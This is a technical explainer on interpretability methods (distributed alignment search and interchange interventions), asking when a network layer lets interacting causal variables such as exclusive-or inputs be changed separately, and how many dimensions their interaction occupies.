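# Joint versus separate subspaces for interacting causal variables in neural networks

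## Variables, subspaces and interchange interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which holds its intermediate results as a list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by what those numbers do. They often propose that the network carries out a short algorithm with a few named quantities, such as a count or a truth value. To test this, they look for each quantity in a layer, change it there, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The test is harder when the algorithm combines two quantities by something other than addition, such as a product, an exclusive-or, or a rule in which one quantity determines how the other affects the result. In some layers a researcher can change either quantity alone, while in others the two can only be changed together.

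Psychologists have used the following task to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, two on the left and two on the right, and the correct answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. The obvious solution is to compute "left pair equal" and "right pair equal" and then compare them. If a network solves the task perfectly, can a researcher change "left pair equal" inside it without changing "right pair equal"?

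### Directions in a layer

A layer with $d$ neurons produces $d$ numbers for each input, which form the layer's activation vector $h$, a point in a $d$-dimensional space. Networks often spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities, so it is natural to look for a quantity in a subspace, the set of all vectors that come from scaling and adding a few chosen directions. Lines and planes through the origin are subspaces of one and two dimensions. The orthogonal projection of $h$ onto a subspace is the point of the subspace nearest to $h$. A change of basis rewrites the same vector in new coordinates, and a rotation is a change of basis that keeps all lengths and angles.

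Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why the choice of coordinates matters with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden layer turns the input vector by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

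and the output is True when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. Now run the network on (0, 1), but give $h_1$ the value it has on (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the first neuron carried $x_1$, the network should behave as though both inputs were true. The sum comes to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays False. Turn the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, though, and its two coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing the first of these and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, and the output is True. Both quantities were in the layer all along, at an angle to the neurons.

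### What it means to implement an algorithm

The theory behind such tests treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable from others. The algorithm for the two-pairs task has four input variables, one output variable and two intermediate variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal". The intermediate variables are the high-level variables. Intervening on one of them means overriding its mechanism with a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it.

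Correct answers alone do not show which algorithm a network implements. Geiger, Wu and colleagues consider two rivals for the same task. In one, the only intermediate variable is the equality of the left pair; in the other it is the identity of the first object, with all the real work left to the last step. Both rivals solve the task perfectly. They differ from the two-equalities algorithm in what would happen if someone changed an intermediate value partway through, and so the definition of implementation has to cover interventions. It is relative to an alignment, which assigns a part of the network to each high-level variable and a function $\tau$ that translates the part's activations into the variable's values. The network $\mathcal{L}$ implements the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ under that alignment when, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets a part $I$ to $i$,

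$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

In words: intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Nobody knows in advance which activation values inside the network stand for "left pair unequal", so an interchange intervention copies values from another run. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, and replaces part of the base run's activations with the same part of the source run's.

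Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C), whose left pair is equal and right pair unequal, and the source input is (D, E, F, F), whose left pair is unequal and right pair equal. The correct output for both is False. If we copy only the value of "left pair equal" from the source to the base, the algorithm has two unequal pairs and outputs True. If we copy both variables, it outputs False. A network that outputs True after the single-variable replacement has produced an answer that it would not get from either input alone or from copying both variables. This makes the two-pairs task useful for finding separate variables.

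In a small enough network, one can check every interchange intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set the weights of one by hand so that four of the eight neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to left equality and the other four to right equality. Each input has one of three shapes in each of four positions, so there are 81 inputs, 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. In a trained network, one does not know in advance which neurons correspond to which variable, and cannot find out by looking at the weights.

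### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the map.

1. Choose a layer, and a number $k$ of dimensions for the variable.
2. Start from some rotation $R$ of the layer's $d$-dimensional space. Reserve the first $k$ rotated coordinates for the variable and leave the remaining $d-k$ for everything else.
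3. Run the network on a base and a source input and rotate both activation vectors.
4. In the rotated base vector, overwrite the first $k$ coordinates with the source's.
5. Rotate back, put the result in place of the original activations, and let the rest of the network run.
6. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the matching intervention, and adjust $R$ to shrink the difference.

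Steps 3 to 6 repeat over many pairs of inputs. The network's weights stay frozen throughout; only the rotation changes. Write $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source activation vectors, $P_1$ for the projection that keeps the first $k$ rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero, and $P_0$ for the projection that does the reverse. The replacement is then

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_b + P_1 R\,h_s\big).$$

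Replacing only one block doesn't require learning the whole rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a language model reasons about cyclic concepts, learns only a $d \times k$ matrix $V$ with orthonormal columns. The replacement is then $h^{*} = h_b + VV^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$, which takes the part of the difference between the two runs that lies inside the subspace and adds it to the base. Everything perpendicular to the subspace is unchanged at that layer. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) likens the operation to changing one variable's value in a computer program while the others keep theirs. The comparison holds only if the other variables lie in the unchanged part.

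In DAS, the experimenter chooses the subspace size $k$, and gradient descent learns only the rotation. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) mostly try two sizes, 16 dimensions and half the layer, and keep the better one. Boundless DAS, a later variant of DAS, learns the sizes along with the rotation.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Over $n$ tested combinations of base and source,

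$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output on } b \text{ with } h^{*} = \text{algorithm's output on } b \text{ with the variable from } s\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy. On a True/False task with balanced labels, guessing earns 50%, so a figure of 0.55 means next to nothing. Even a high one has its limits: it supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs that researchers tried, as *PLOT* (2026) points out, and does not by itself prove that the network implements the algorithm exactly.

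Two high-level variables need two blocks and, for the full test, two source inputs. The rotated space splits into a block for "left pair equal", a block for "right pair equal" and a remainder, with projections $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_0$:

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_b + P_1 R\,h_{s_1} + P_2 R\,h_{s_2}\big).$$

Let the base be (A, A, B, B), where both pairs are equal and the answer is True. The first source, (C, D, E, E), has an unequal left pair, and the second, (F, F, G, H), has an unequal right pair. Replacing only the left block from the first source should change the answer to False, and so should replacing only the right block from the second. Replacing both blocks, each from its own source, should leave the answer True. Geiger, Wu and colleagues mix these cases at random in their training data, sometimes swapping one variable from a single source and sometimes both variables from two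 sources, so the same rotation has to work for every combination.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues identify two properties that make interventions behave as though they act on distinct variables. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Replacing non-overlapping blocks of coordinates automatically has both properties, but a researcher still has to find out whether the blocks line up with the variables. If they do, the variables have separate subspaces, which share only the zero vector and each allow one variable to be changed without changing the other. The alternative is a joint subspace. Replacing all of it sets both variables at once, and no part of it sets one alone. The two values in a pair such as "left unequal, right equal" must therefore come from the same source.

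### Orthogonal, or merely without a shared direction

A rotation preserves right angles, so the blocks that DAS finds are always perpendicular to one another in the original layer. This is a stronger condition than sharing only the zero vector, because two lines that cross at 45 degrees meet the weaker condition without being perpendicular.

Suppose a layer of two neurons stores quantities $a$ and $b$ as

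$$h = a\,(1,0) + b\,(1,1) = (a+b,\; b).$$

If the base has $a = b = 0$ and the source has $a = b = 1$, then $h$ is $(0,0)$ for the base and $(2,1)$ for the source. Carrying over $a$ alone should produce $(1,0)$. Replacing the orthogonal projection onto the direction $(1,0)$ gives $(2,0)$, which leaves $b$ at 0 but sets $a$ to 2, because the first neuron also encodes $b$. Replacing the projection onto the direction perpendicular to $(1,1)$ gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, which has the correct $a$ but changes $b$ to −0.5. No rotation gets both right for every pair of inputs. The linear map that sends $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(h_1 - h_2,\; h_2)$ recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly, and replacing its first coordinate carries over $a$ without changing $b$. Orthogonal DAS therefore cannot fully isolate the two variables here, although they have separate subspaces.

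The alignment map is the function that a researcher applies to the activations before replacing parts of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues define the intervention for any invertible map, then restrict themselves to rotations, which are easier to implement. Later work has kept this restriction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a test of whether a network's state can be transformed into orthogonal subspaces that encode the variables, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses the same orthogonal split to look for number and unit differences in language models.

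Independent causal variables need not have orthogonal subspaces, although introductions to the method sometimes present orthogonality as a consequence of independence. Laird (2024), in the tutorial *Distributed Alignment Search*, writes that since the causal variables are independent, "these subspaces must be orthogonal to each other". But independence means that any value of $a$ can occur with any value of $b$, or that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other, while orthogonality concerns the angle between two directions in a layer. In the example above, the directions would still meet at 45 degrees if two fair coins set $a$ and $b$. The angle can also change without affecting what the network computes. If the next step is a matrix of weights, one can change the angle by stretching the layer along some direction, and keep every output the same by shrinking the weights to compensate.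 Orthogonality doesn't imply independence either, since a layer can store two strongly correlated quantities on two different neurons, whose directions are at right angles.

Using general invertible linear maps instead of rotations lets a researcher find variables that rotations miss, but it makes a high IIA weaker evidence for any particular algorithm. Grant and colleagues trained gated recurrent units, networks that update a hidden state one token at a time, to read a run of tokens and then produce the same number of tokens. The algorithm they proposed has two variables, a count and a phase that records whether the network is still reading or already responding. When both phases used the same token, rotations gave fairly low IIA, while general invertible linear maps gave over 95% for both variables. But those maps did equally well for a different algorithm that keeps two running counts,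 probably because the single count is the difference between them. So Grant and colleagues do not conclude that these networks have distinct count and phase variables in the way that networks with high scores under rotation do. They also found that wider networks align better under rotations, and suggest, without testing it, that two subspaces are more likely to be orthogonal when there are more dimensions.

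### What counts as an interaction

Whether two variables interact is a further matter, and it has an exact definition. A function $f(a,b)$ contains an interaction if no choice of functions $g$ and $k$ makes it equal to $g(a) + k(b)$. For two variables that take the values 0 and 1, a two-by-two table settles it. Here is the sum $a + b$:

| | $b=0$ | $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a=1$ | 1 | 2 |

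And here is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1:

| | $b=0$ | $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a=1$ | 1 | 0 |

In the table for the sum, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 whatever $b$ is. In the table for exclusive-or it adds 1 when $b$ is 0 and takes away 1 when $b$ is 1. The quantity to compute is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0),$$

which is 0 for the sum and −2 for exclusive-or. If $f$ equals $g(a) + k(b)$, every term cancels and the result must be zero. Conversely, if the result is zero, then $g(a) = f(a,0)$ and $k(b) = f(0,b) - f(0,0)$ reproduce the whole table. With more than two values per variable, the same test has to give zero for every choice of two rows and two columns. A product fails it: moving $a$ to $a'$ and $b$ to $b'$ leaves $(a'-a)(b'-b)$.

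Averages show this too. The exclusive-or table has a mean of 0.5, as does each row and column, so neither variable has any effect on average. All the variation in the table comes from the interaction between the two variables. The answer in the two-pairs task is exclusive-or with True and False exchanged, so its variation also comes entirely from the interaction.

The test also applies to activation vectors, one coordinate at a time, and its result there can differ from its result on the output. In the network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$", the output table has a single 1 and three 0s, so the test gives 1, which indicates an interaction. The hidden vectors for the four inputs are (0, 0), (0.94, 0.34), (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). The last is the sum of the two before it, so the test gives zero in both coordinates. The hidden layer adds a contribution from $x_1$ to a contribution from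 $x_2$, and the interaction appears only at the threshold that follows.

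## When two interacting variables can be changed separately

In the network for "$x_1$ and $x_2$", the answer contains an interaction but the hidden layer does not. Whether a researcher can change one variable alone depends on where the interaction arises, so it helps to name three functions. The algorithm $f(a,b)$ gives the correct output for each pair of values. The layer function $h(a,b)$ gives the activation vector that the network produces for that pair. The downstream computation $\psi$ is everything the network does after the layer, and it turns the vector into an output. A network that always answers correctly satisfies

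$$f(a,b) = \psi\big(h(a,b)\big).$$

An interaction in $f$ can come from $h$, from $\psi$, or from both. A small network can compute exclusive-or with $a$ and $b$ held on two neurons in its first layer. Its second layer computes $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, a+b-1)$, and the output is the first value minus twice the second.

| $(a,b)$ | First layer | Second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
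| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

In the first layer, replacing the first neuron's value changes only $a$. In the second layer, no method can change $a$ alone. With base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 0), carrying over $a$ should give (1, 1) and an output of 0. With the same base and source input (0, 1), nothing should change and the output should stay at 1. But the second-layer vectors for base and source are all (1, 0), so any rule for combining them gives the same output in both cases. The algorithm is exclusive-or at both layers, and only the layer function differs.

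### The parts of an activation vector

Averaging splits a layer's vector into the contributions of the two variables and a remainder:

$$h(a,b) = m + \alpha(a) + \beta(b) + \gamma(a,b).$$

Here $m$ is the mean over all pairs of values. The vector $\alpha(a)$ is the mean over all pairs with that value of $a$, minus $m$, and $\beta(b)$ is defined the same way for $b$. The remainder, $\gamma(a,b)$, is the interaction term. If it is zero for every pair, the layer has an additive representation.

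Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, show that this split is unique and extend it to any number of variables. They illustrate it with the vectors that language models assign to words. "Woman", "man", "queen" and "king" vary in gender and in royalty, and the interaction term for "woman" is a quarter of

$$\text{woman} - \text{man} - \text{queen} + \text{king}.$$

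The interaction term is zero exactly when the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", so that the four words form a parallelogram. The parallelogram need not be a rectangle, and Trager and colleagues point out that the contributions of different variables are generally not orthogonal. An invertible linear map can change the angle between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but cannot create or remove an interaction term, because it acts on each of the four parts separately.

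### Why an additive layer is enough

Let $A$ be the span of all the vectors $\alpha(a)$, and let $B$ be the span of all the vectors $\beta(b)$. If the layer is additive and $A$ and $B$ share only the zero vector, then a linear replacement can change $a$ alone, whatever the algorithm does with it afterwards.

To prove this, choose a basis of $A$ and a basis of $B$. Together they are linearly independent, since otherwise some nonzero vector would lie in both spans. Add more vectors until they span the whole layer. Let $P$ be the linear map that keeps the coordinates belonging to $A$ and sets all the others to zero. It leaves every vector in $A$ as it is and sends every vector in $B$ to zero. Now take a base with values $a$ and $b$ and a source with values $a'$ and $b'$. The mean cancels in the difference between their vectors:

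$$h(a',b') - h(a,b) = \big[\alpha(a') - \alpha(a)\big] + \big[\beta(b') - \beta(b)\big].$$

Applying $P$ keeps the first bracket and removes the second. Adding the result to the base gives

$$h^{*} = h(a,b) + \alpha(a') - \alpha(a) = m + \alpha(a') + \beta(b) = h(a',b).$$

This is exactly the vector that the network produces on a real input with the values $a'$ and $b$, so the downstream computation outputs $f(a',b)$. The calculation doesn't depend on the form of $f$, which could be a product, an exclusive-or or an arbitrary table of answers.

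The proof assumes that every value of $a$ occurs with every value of $b$. If $a'$ and $b$ never occur together, no real input produces $h(a',b)$, so correct answers on real inputs don't guarantee anything about it. Layers also carry other information, such as which objects are in the two pairs. This information causes no problem if it adds a separate term to the vector and no nonzero vector in $A$ is a linear combination of that term's directions and those of $B$. The map $P$ then removes the source's extra information along with $b'$, and the base keeps its own extra information.

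*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* contains a related theorem about replacing individual coordinates of one vector in a set with those of another. The result always stays in the set if and only if the set is a Cartesian product, meaning that every value of one coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. A filled circle of radius $r$ is not a product, because combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point outside the circle, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. An additive layer whose spans share only zero is a product in the right coordinates.

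If the replacement has to reproduce $h(a',b)$ exactly, an additive layer is also necessary. Suppose that some matrix $P$ does this for every base and source. Then $P$ must leave unchanged any difference between two vectors with the same $b$, and must send to zero any difference between two vectors with the same $a$. Consider

$$\Delta = h(a',b') - h(a',b) - h(a,b') + h(a,b),$$

which is the two-by-two test for an interaction, applied to vectors. Grouped one way, $\Delta$ is a difference of two changes in $b$, so $P\Delta = 0$. Grouped the other way, it is a difference of two changes in $a$, so $P\Delta = \Delta$. Hence $\Delta = 0$ for every choice of values, and the layer has no interaction term.

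Even in an additive layer, the two variables can't be changed separately if their spans overlap. For example, the first neuron in the second layer of the exclusive-or network holds $a+b$, which contains no interaction. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie along the same line, so a sum of 1 could mean that either variable is 1.

An orthogonal projection can keep all of $A$ and remove all of $B$ only if their subspaces are orthogonal. In that case, DAS with a rotation is enough. If they are not orthogonal, as with the two directions at 45 degrees, exact replacement needs a general linear map.

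### Logical "and" in two neurons

The "and" network of Geiger and colleagues meets all the conditions. Its output depends on the sum of its two hidden neurons, which in terms of the inputs is

$$h_1 + h_2 = (0.94 + 0.34)\,x_1 + (0.94 - 0.34)\,x_2 = 1.28\,x_1 + 0.60\,x_2.$$

The sum is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.60 when only $x_2$ is true, 1.28 when only $x_1$ is true, and 1.88 when both are true. Only the last sum exceeds the threshold of 1.8, so both inputs must be true, even though $x_1$ adds more than twice as much as $x_2$.

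The hidden layer is additive, and its directions for $x_1$ and $x_2$, (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94), are perpendicular, so a rotation is enough to separate them.

Replacing the component along (0.94, 0.34) gives the output that the algorithm predicts for all 16 combinations of a base and a source. Replacing the first neuron instead gives the right output on 15, failing only on the earlier example with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). A network that always output False would be right on 12, because the predicted answer is True only when the source has $x_1 = 1$ and the base has $x_2 = 1$. The threshold keeps most of the errors in the vector from changing the output, so a subspace that mixes the two variables still scores 94%.

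### Interactions that a change of scale removes

The variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not interact in the weighted sum $1.28\,x_1 + 0.60\,x_2$, but they do in the True or False answer based on it. Statisticians have long known that an interaction can depend on the scale of the outcome. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive.

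A product of positive numbers is the standard case, since $\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 data points in which the outcome is the exponential of $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise. The estimated interaction is significant when the outcome itself is regressed on the two variables, but when its logarithm is used, the estimate is −0.018, which is not significantly different from zero. Taking logarithms can also introduce an interaction. In lung cancer data that Berrington de González and Cox discuss, smoking alone multiplies the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The combined figure is far below the 221 expected under a multiplicative rule, and not significantly different from the 30.9 expected under an additive one.

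A network that multiplies positive numbers can avoid an interaction in its layers by storing logarithms and leaving the exponential to the downstream computation. If $\log a$ and $\log b$ have separate directions, a researcher can change either one without changing the other. If the layer stores only their sum on a single neuron, the layer is still additive in $\log a$ and $\log b$, but the researcher can change only the product.

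Exclusive-or is different. Berrington de González and Cox note that no transformation of the outcome can remove an interaction in which an effect changes direction on average, as when a treatment helps men and harms women. The effect of $a$ in exclusive-or reverses in this way when $b$ changes. Let $t$ be any rescaling of the output. The two-by-two test then gives

$$t(0) - t(1) - t(1) + t(0) = 2\,\big[t(0) - t(1)\big],$$

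which is zero only if the rescaling makes the two answers identical.

The same test gives $t(1) - t(0)$ for "and", so relabelling its two answers doesn't remove the interaction either. But "and" is the result of applying a threshold to an additive score, and exclusive-or never is. If a score $s$ is additive, then

$$s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1).$$

Exclusive-or would require both scores on the left to be above the threshold and both on the right to be at or below it, or the reverse if high scores mean 0, so the two sums could not be equal.

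Networks that answer yes or no usually end with a weighted sum of the last hidden layer and a threshold. If that layer were additive in the two variables, the weighted sum would be too, and no threshold on an additive sum can compute exclusive-or. Such a network therefore needs an interaction term in its last hidden layer to compute exclusive-or, but not to compute "and".

### A layer where neither variable can be changed alone

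Let $a$ and $b$ each be +1 or −1, and let the layer hold both of them together with their product:

$$h(a,b) = (a,\; b,\; ab).$$

The output is the sign of the third coordinate, so it is +1 when the two values match and −1 when they differ. This is the negation of exclusive-or. The value of $a$ can be read from the first neuron without error, but replacing that neuron's value does not change the output. Replacing the third neuron's value transfers the product of both source values.

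Some cleverly chosen mixture of the three coordinates might do better. Every linear method makes a replacement of the form $h^{*} = h + P(h' - h)$ for some 3 × 3 matrix $P$, whether it uses a rotation or a general linear map, and whatever size of subspace it replaces. The third coordinate of the result is

$$h^{*}_3 = ab + P_{31}(a'-a) + P_{32}(b'-b) + P_{33}(a'b'-ab).$$

Suppose that $P$ sets $a$ alone, so that the output is always $a'b$. Two kinds of source lead to a contradiction.

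- The source has the opposite $a$ and the same $b$. The output should flip from $ab$ to $-ab$, so $h^{*}_3$ times $ab$ must be negative: $1 - 2P_{31}b - 2P_{33} < 0$. This has to hold for $b = 1$ and for $b = -1$. Averaging the two inequalities removes $P_{31}$ and leaves $P_{33} > \tfrac12$.
- The source has the same $a$ and the opposite $b$. The output should not change, so $h^{*}_3$ times $ab$ must be positive: $1 - 2P_{32}a - 2P_{33} > 0$. This has to hold for both values of $a$, and averaging leaves $P_{33} < \tfrac12$.

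No linear replacement sets $a$ alone, because that would require a number both above and below one half. The third coordinate would have to change with the source when $a$ differs and stay fixed when $b$ differs, but either change has the same effect on the product. By symmetry, no linear replacement sets $b$ alone.

The best general linear replacement gives the right output on 12 of the 16 combinations of base and source. One replacement that achieves this keeps the first two coordinates and sets the third to $h'_3 + 2(h'_2 - h_2)$. The best rotation is right on 11, and with no intervention the output is right on 8. If all combinations are tested equally often, IIA is therefore at most 75%, or 69% with ordinary DAS, which uses a rotation.

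The result doesn't depend on this particular layer. Take any layer of any width, let the output be the sign of a weighted sum $s = w \cdot h + c$, and suppose that the network correctly outputs $ab$. For a given matrix $P$, let $q(a,b) = w \cdot P\,h(a,b)$. After a replacement, the score is $s(a,b) + q(a',b') - q(a,b)$. Define two sums over the four pairs of values:

$$S = \sum ab\,s(a,b), \qquad T = \sum ab\,q(a,b).$$

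If sources with the opposite $a$ and the same $b$ always flip the output, adding the four inequalities gives $S - 2T < 0$. If sources with the same $a$ and the opposite $b$ never flip it, adding those four gives $S - 2T > 0$. Both can't hold, so when a network computes exclusive-or from a layer with a weighted sum and a threshold, no linear replacement in that layer can set one variable without the other. Separate linear subspaces can exist only earlier in the network, where a nonlinear step still comes before the weighted sum.

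The proof covers only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) also allows nonlinear alignment maps. One such map sends $(x, y, z)$ to $(x, y, z - xy)$, which turns the layer into $(a, b, 0)$. Replacing the first coordinate then sets $a$.

### Interaction terms that do no harm

If the downstream computation multiplies the first two coordinates of the layer $(a, b, ab)$ and ignores the third, replacing the first coordinate with $a'$ still gives the correct output, $a'b$. The resulting vector is $(a', b, ab)$. When $a' \neq a$ and $b \neq 0$, its third coordinate is wrong and no real input produces it, but this doesn't affect the output. An additive layer is therefore sufficient but not necessary for changing one variable's effect on the output.

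More generally, suppose that $P$ keeps $A$ and sends both $B$ and the interaction term to zero. The vector after the replacement then differs from the correct one by

$$h^{*} - h(a',b) = \gamma(a,b) - \gamma(a',b).$$

The output is right if the downstream computation doesn't respond to this difference. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* defines the behavioral null-space as the set of changes to a layer's vector that leave the output the same for every vector in a given set. Such changes don't undermine a claim about the output, but they may undermine a claim about the steps that lead to it, since a later layer can respond to the change before the effect cancels out. A change that has no effect on the output in the tested contexts may also alter it in others.

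Replacing one coordinate can still work if the network uses the interaction term a little. Suppose the output is the sign of $h_1h_2 + c\,h_3$. After the first coordinate is replaced, the output is the sign of $a'b + c\,ab$. If $c$ is between −1 and 1, the first term determines the sign, so every output is correct. If $c$ is above 1, the output is wrong whenever $a'$ differs from $a$. The layer contains the same interaction term in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell whether the replacement will work by measuring the layer alone.

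Two variables can sometimes be changed separately even when their interaction lies in the same direction as one of them. In the layer $(a,\; 2b + ab)$, the second coordinate is ±3 when $a$ is 1 and ±1 when $a$ is −1. Its size depends on $a$, but its sign is always that of $b$. If the downstream computation uses only the sign, replacing the first coordinate changes $a$ without changing $b$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls a subspace "behaviorally binary" if it affects the output only through its signs.

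In the last layer of a language model or classifier, each possible output $y$ has a vector $v(y)$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(h \cdot v(y))$. The interaction term doesn't affect these probabilities if it is perpendicular to every difference $v(y) - v(y')$. Trager and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs is a factor that depends only on $a$ times a factor that depends only on $b$. The logarithm of the ratio is then additive, with no interaction between $a$ and $b$.

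### How additive trained layers are

There are theoretical reasons to expect additive layers in some networks. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study linear classifiers trained on an image model's fixed vectors, with one classifier for each two-valued concept, such as shape or colour. The training data include only some combinations of concept values. Suppose the classifiers still label every combination correctly, and assign the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. Under standard training, the vectors must then be additive, with orthogonal directions for different concepts, and the converse also holds.

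Under these conditions, a rotation can separate the variables. But the theorem is about reading each concept on its own, and it doesn't cover a network trained only to output a combination such as exclusive-or. Uselis and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation.

They measured how far real models meet the conditions, using the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models on three sets of images that vary several concepts systematically. Sums of one vector per concept accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in the directions that the classifiers use, against 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were close to orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Models in which the sums accounted for more of the variation also did better on combinations of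 concepts that the classifiers hadn't seen. The measurements don't show whether any downstream computation would use the variation that the sums didn't account for.

Whether two variables can be changed separately also depends on the task. Trager and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict a third number from two others. In one dataset, the two inputs were independent once the third number was known. By their theorem, this should make the relevant part of the last layer additive, and the trained networks matched that prediction. With data that lacked this structure, the layer was roughly additive before training but not after.

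Neuroscientists use a similar measure, the parallelism score. For a two-valued variable $a$, it is the average cosine similarity between the steps $h(1,b) - h(0,b)$ at different values of $b$. An additive layer scores 1 for any variable it encodes. A score of 1 doesn't guarantee additivity, because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, if a neuron's activation is $a(1+b)$, the step is 1 when $b$ is 0 and 2 when $b$ is 1, but both steps are in the same direction.

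*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) applies this score to the correct answer in networks with one hidden layer. It varies the arrangement of four groups of inputs from an exclusive-or pattern, which no single threshold on a weighted sum can separate, to one where the two classes are easy to separate. On full exclusive-or, the score was low whichever activation function the neurons used. Once the classes were even slightly separable, networks with tanh neurons, whose response levels off in both directions, largely discarded the arrangement of the inputs and kept the answer. Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero below a threshold and rise steadily above it, kept much more of the input arrangement. So if the two variables describe the inputs, a researcher looking for them after the combining step is more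 likely to find something left to change in a ReLU layer than in a tanh layer.

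## How many dimensions an interaction needs

To change two variables together, a researcher has to replace a subspace large enough to hold everything the layer stores about them. The required size is easy to work out in an additive layer. An interaction term can add directions, whether just one or over a hundred for the same two variables.

### Counting the directions

For two variables $a$ and $b$, the decomposition of Trager and colleagues uses averages to split each of the layer's vectors into the mean $m$, the single-variable parts $\alpha(a)$ and $\beta(b)$, and the interaction term $\gamma(a,b)$. In their example of "woman", "man", "queen" and "king", "king" has the same interaction term as "woman", while "man" and "queen" have its negative. All four interaction terms therefore lie on one line, so the interaction takes up one dimension. Adding it to the other parts, which form a flat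 parallelogram, can turn the four words into the corners of a tetrahedron, which takes up three dimensions.

For larger tables, the number of dimensions each part can span is limited because its terms sum to zero. The vectors $\alpha(a)$ sum to zero, so they span at most $n_a-1$ dimensions, and the vectors $\beta(b)$ likewise span at most $n_b-1$. The interaction terms sum to zero along every row and every column, so the last row and last column follow from the other entries, and the terms span at most $(n_a-1)(n_b-1)$ dimensions. The three limits add up to $n_an_b-1$, the most dimensions that $n_an_b$ points can span around their mean. With more than two variables, there are also terms for triples and larger groups. Three two-valued variables have up to three single-variable directions, three pairwise ones and one for the triple, or seven in all.

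The limits allow a wide range of dimensions. Suppose a network has to find the month that comes $b$ months after month $a$, where $a$ and $b$ each take 12 values. The number of dimensions depends on what a layer stores, as shown below.

| What the layer stores | Single-variable parts | Interaction term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ as numbers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $a$, $b$ and the product $ab$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
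| Each variable as an angle, and the sum of the angles | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Each variable as an angle, and all products of their sines and cosines | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One neuron for each of the 12 possible answers | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| A separate direction for every pair | 22 | 121 | 143 |

The product $ab$ needs only one interaction dimension, however many values $a$ and $b$ can take. If $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of $a$ and $b$, the interaction term is $(a-\bar a)(b-\bar b)$, a single number that multiplies one fixed direction.

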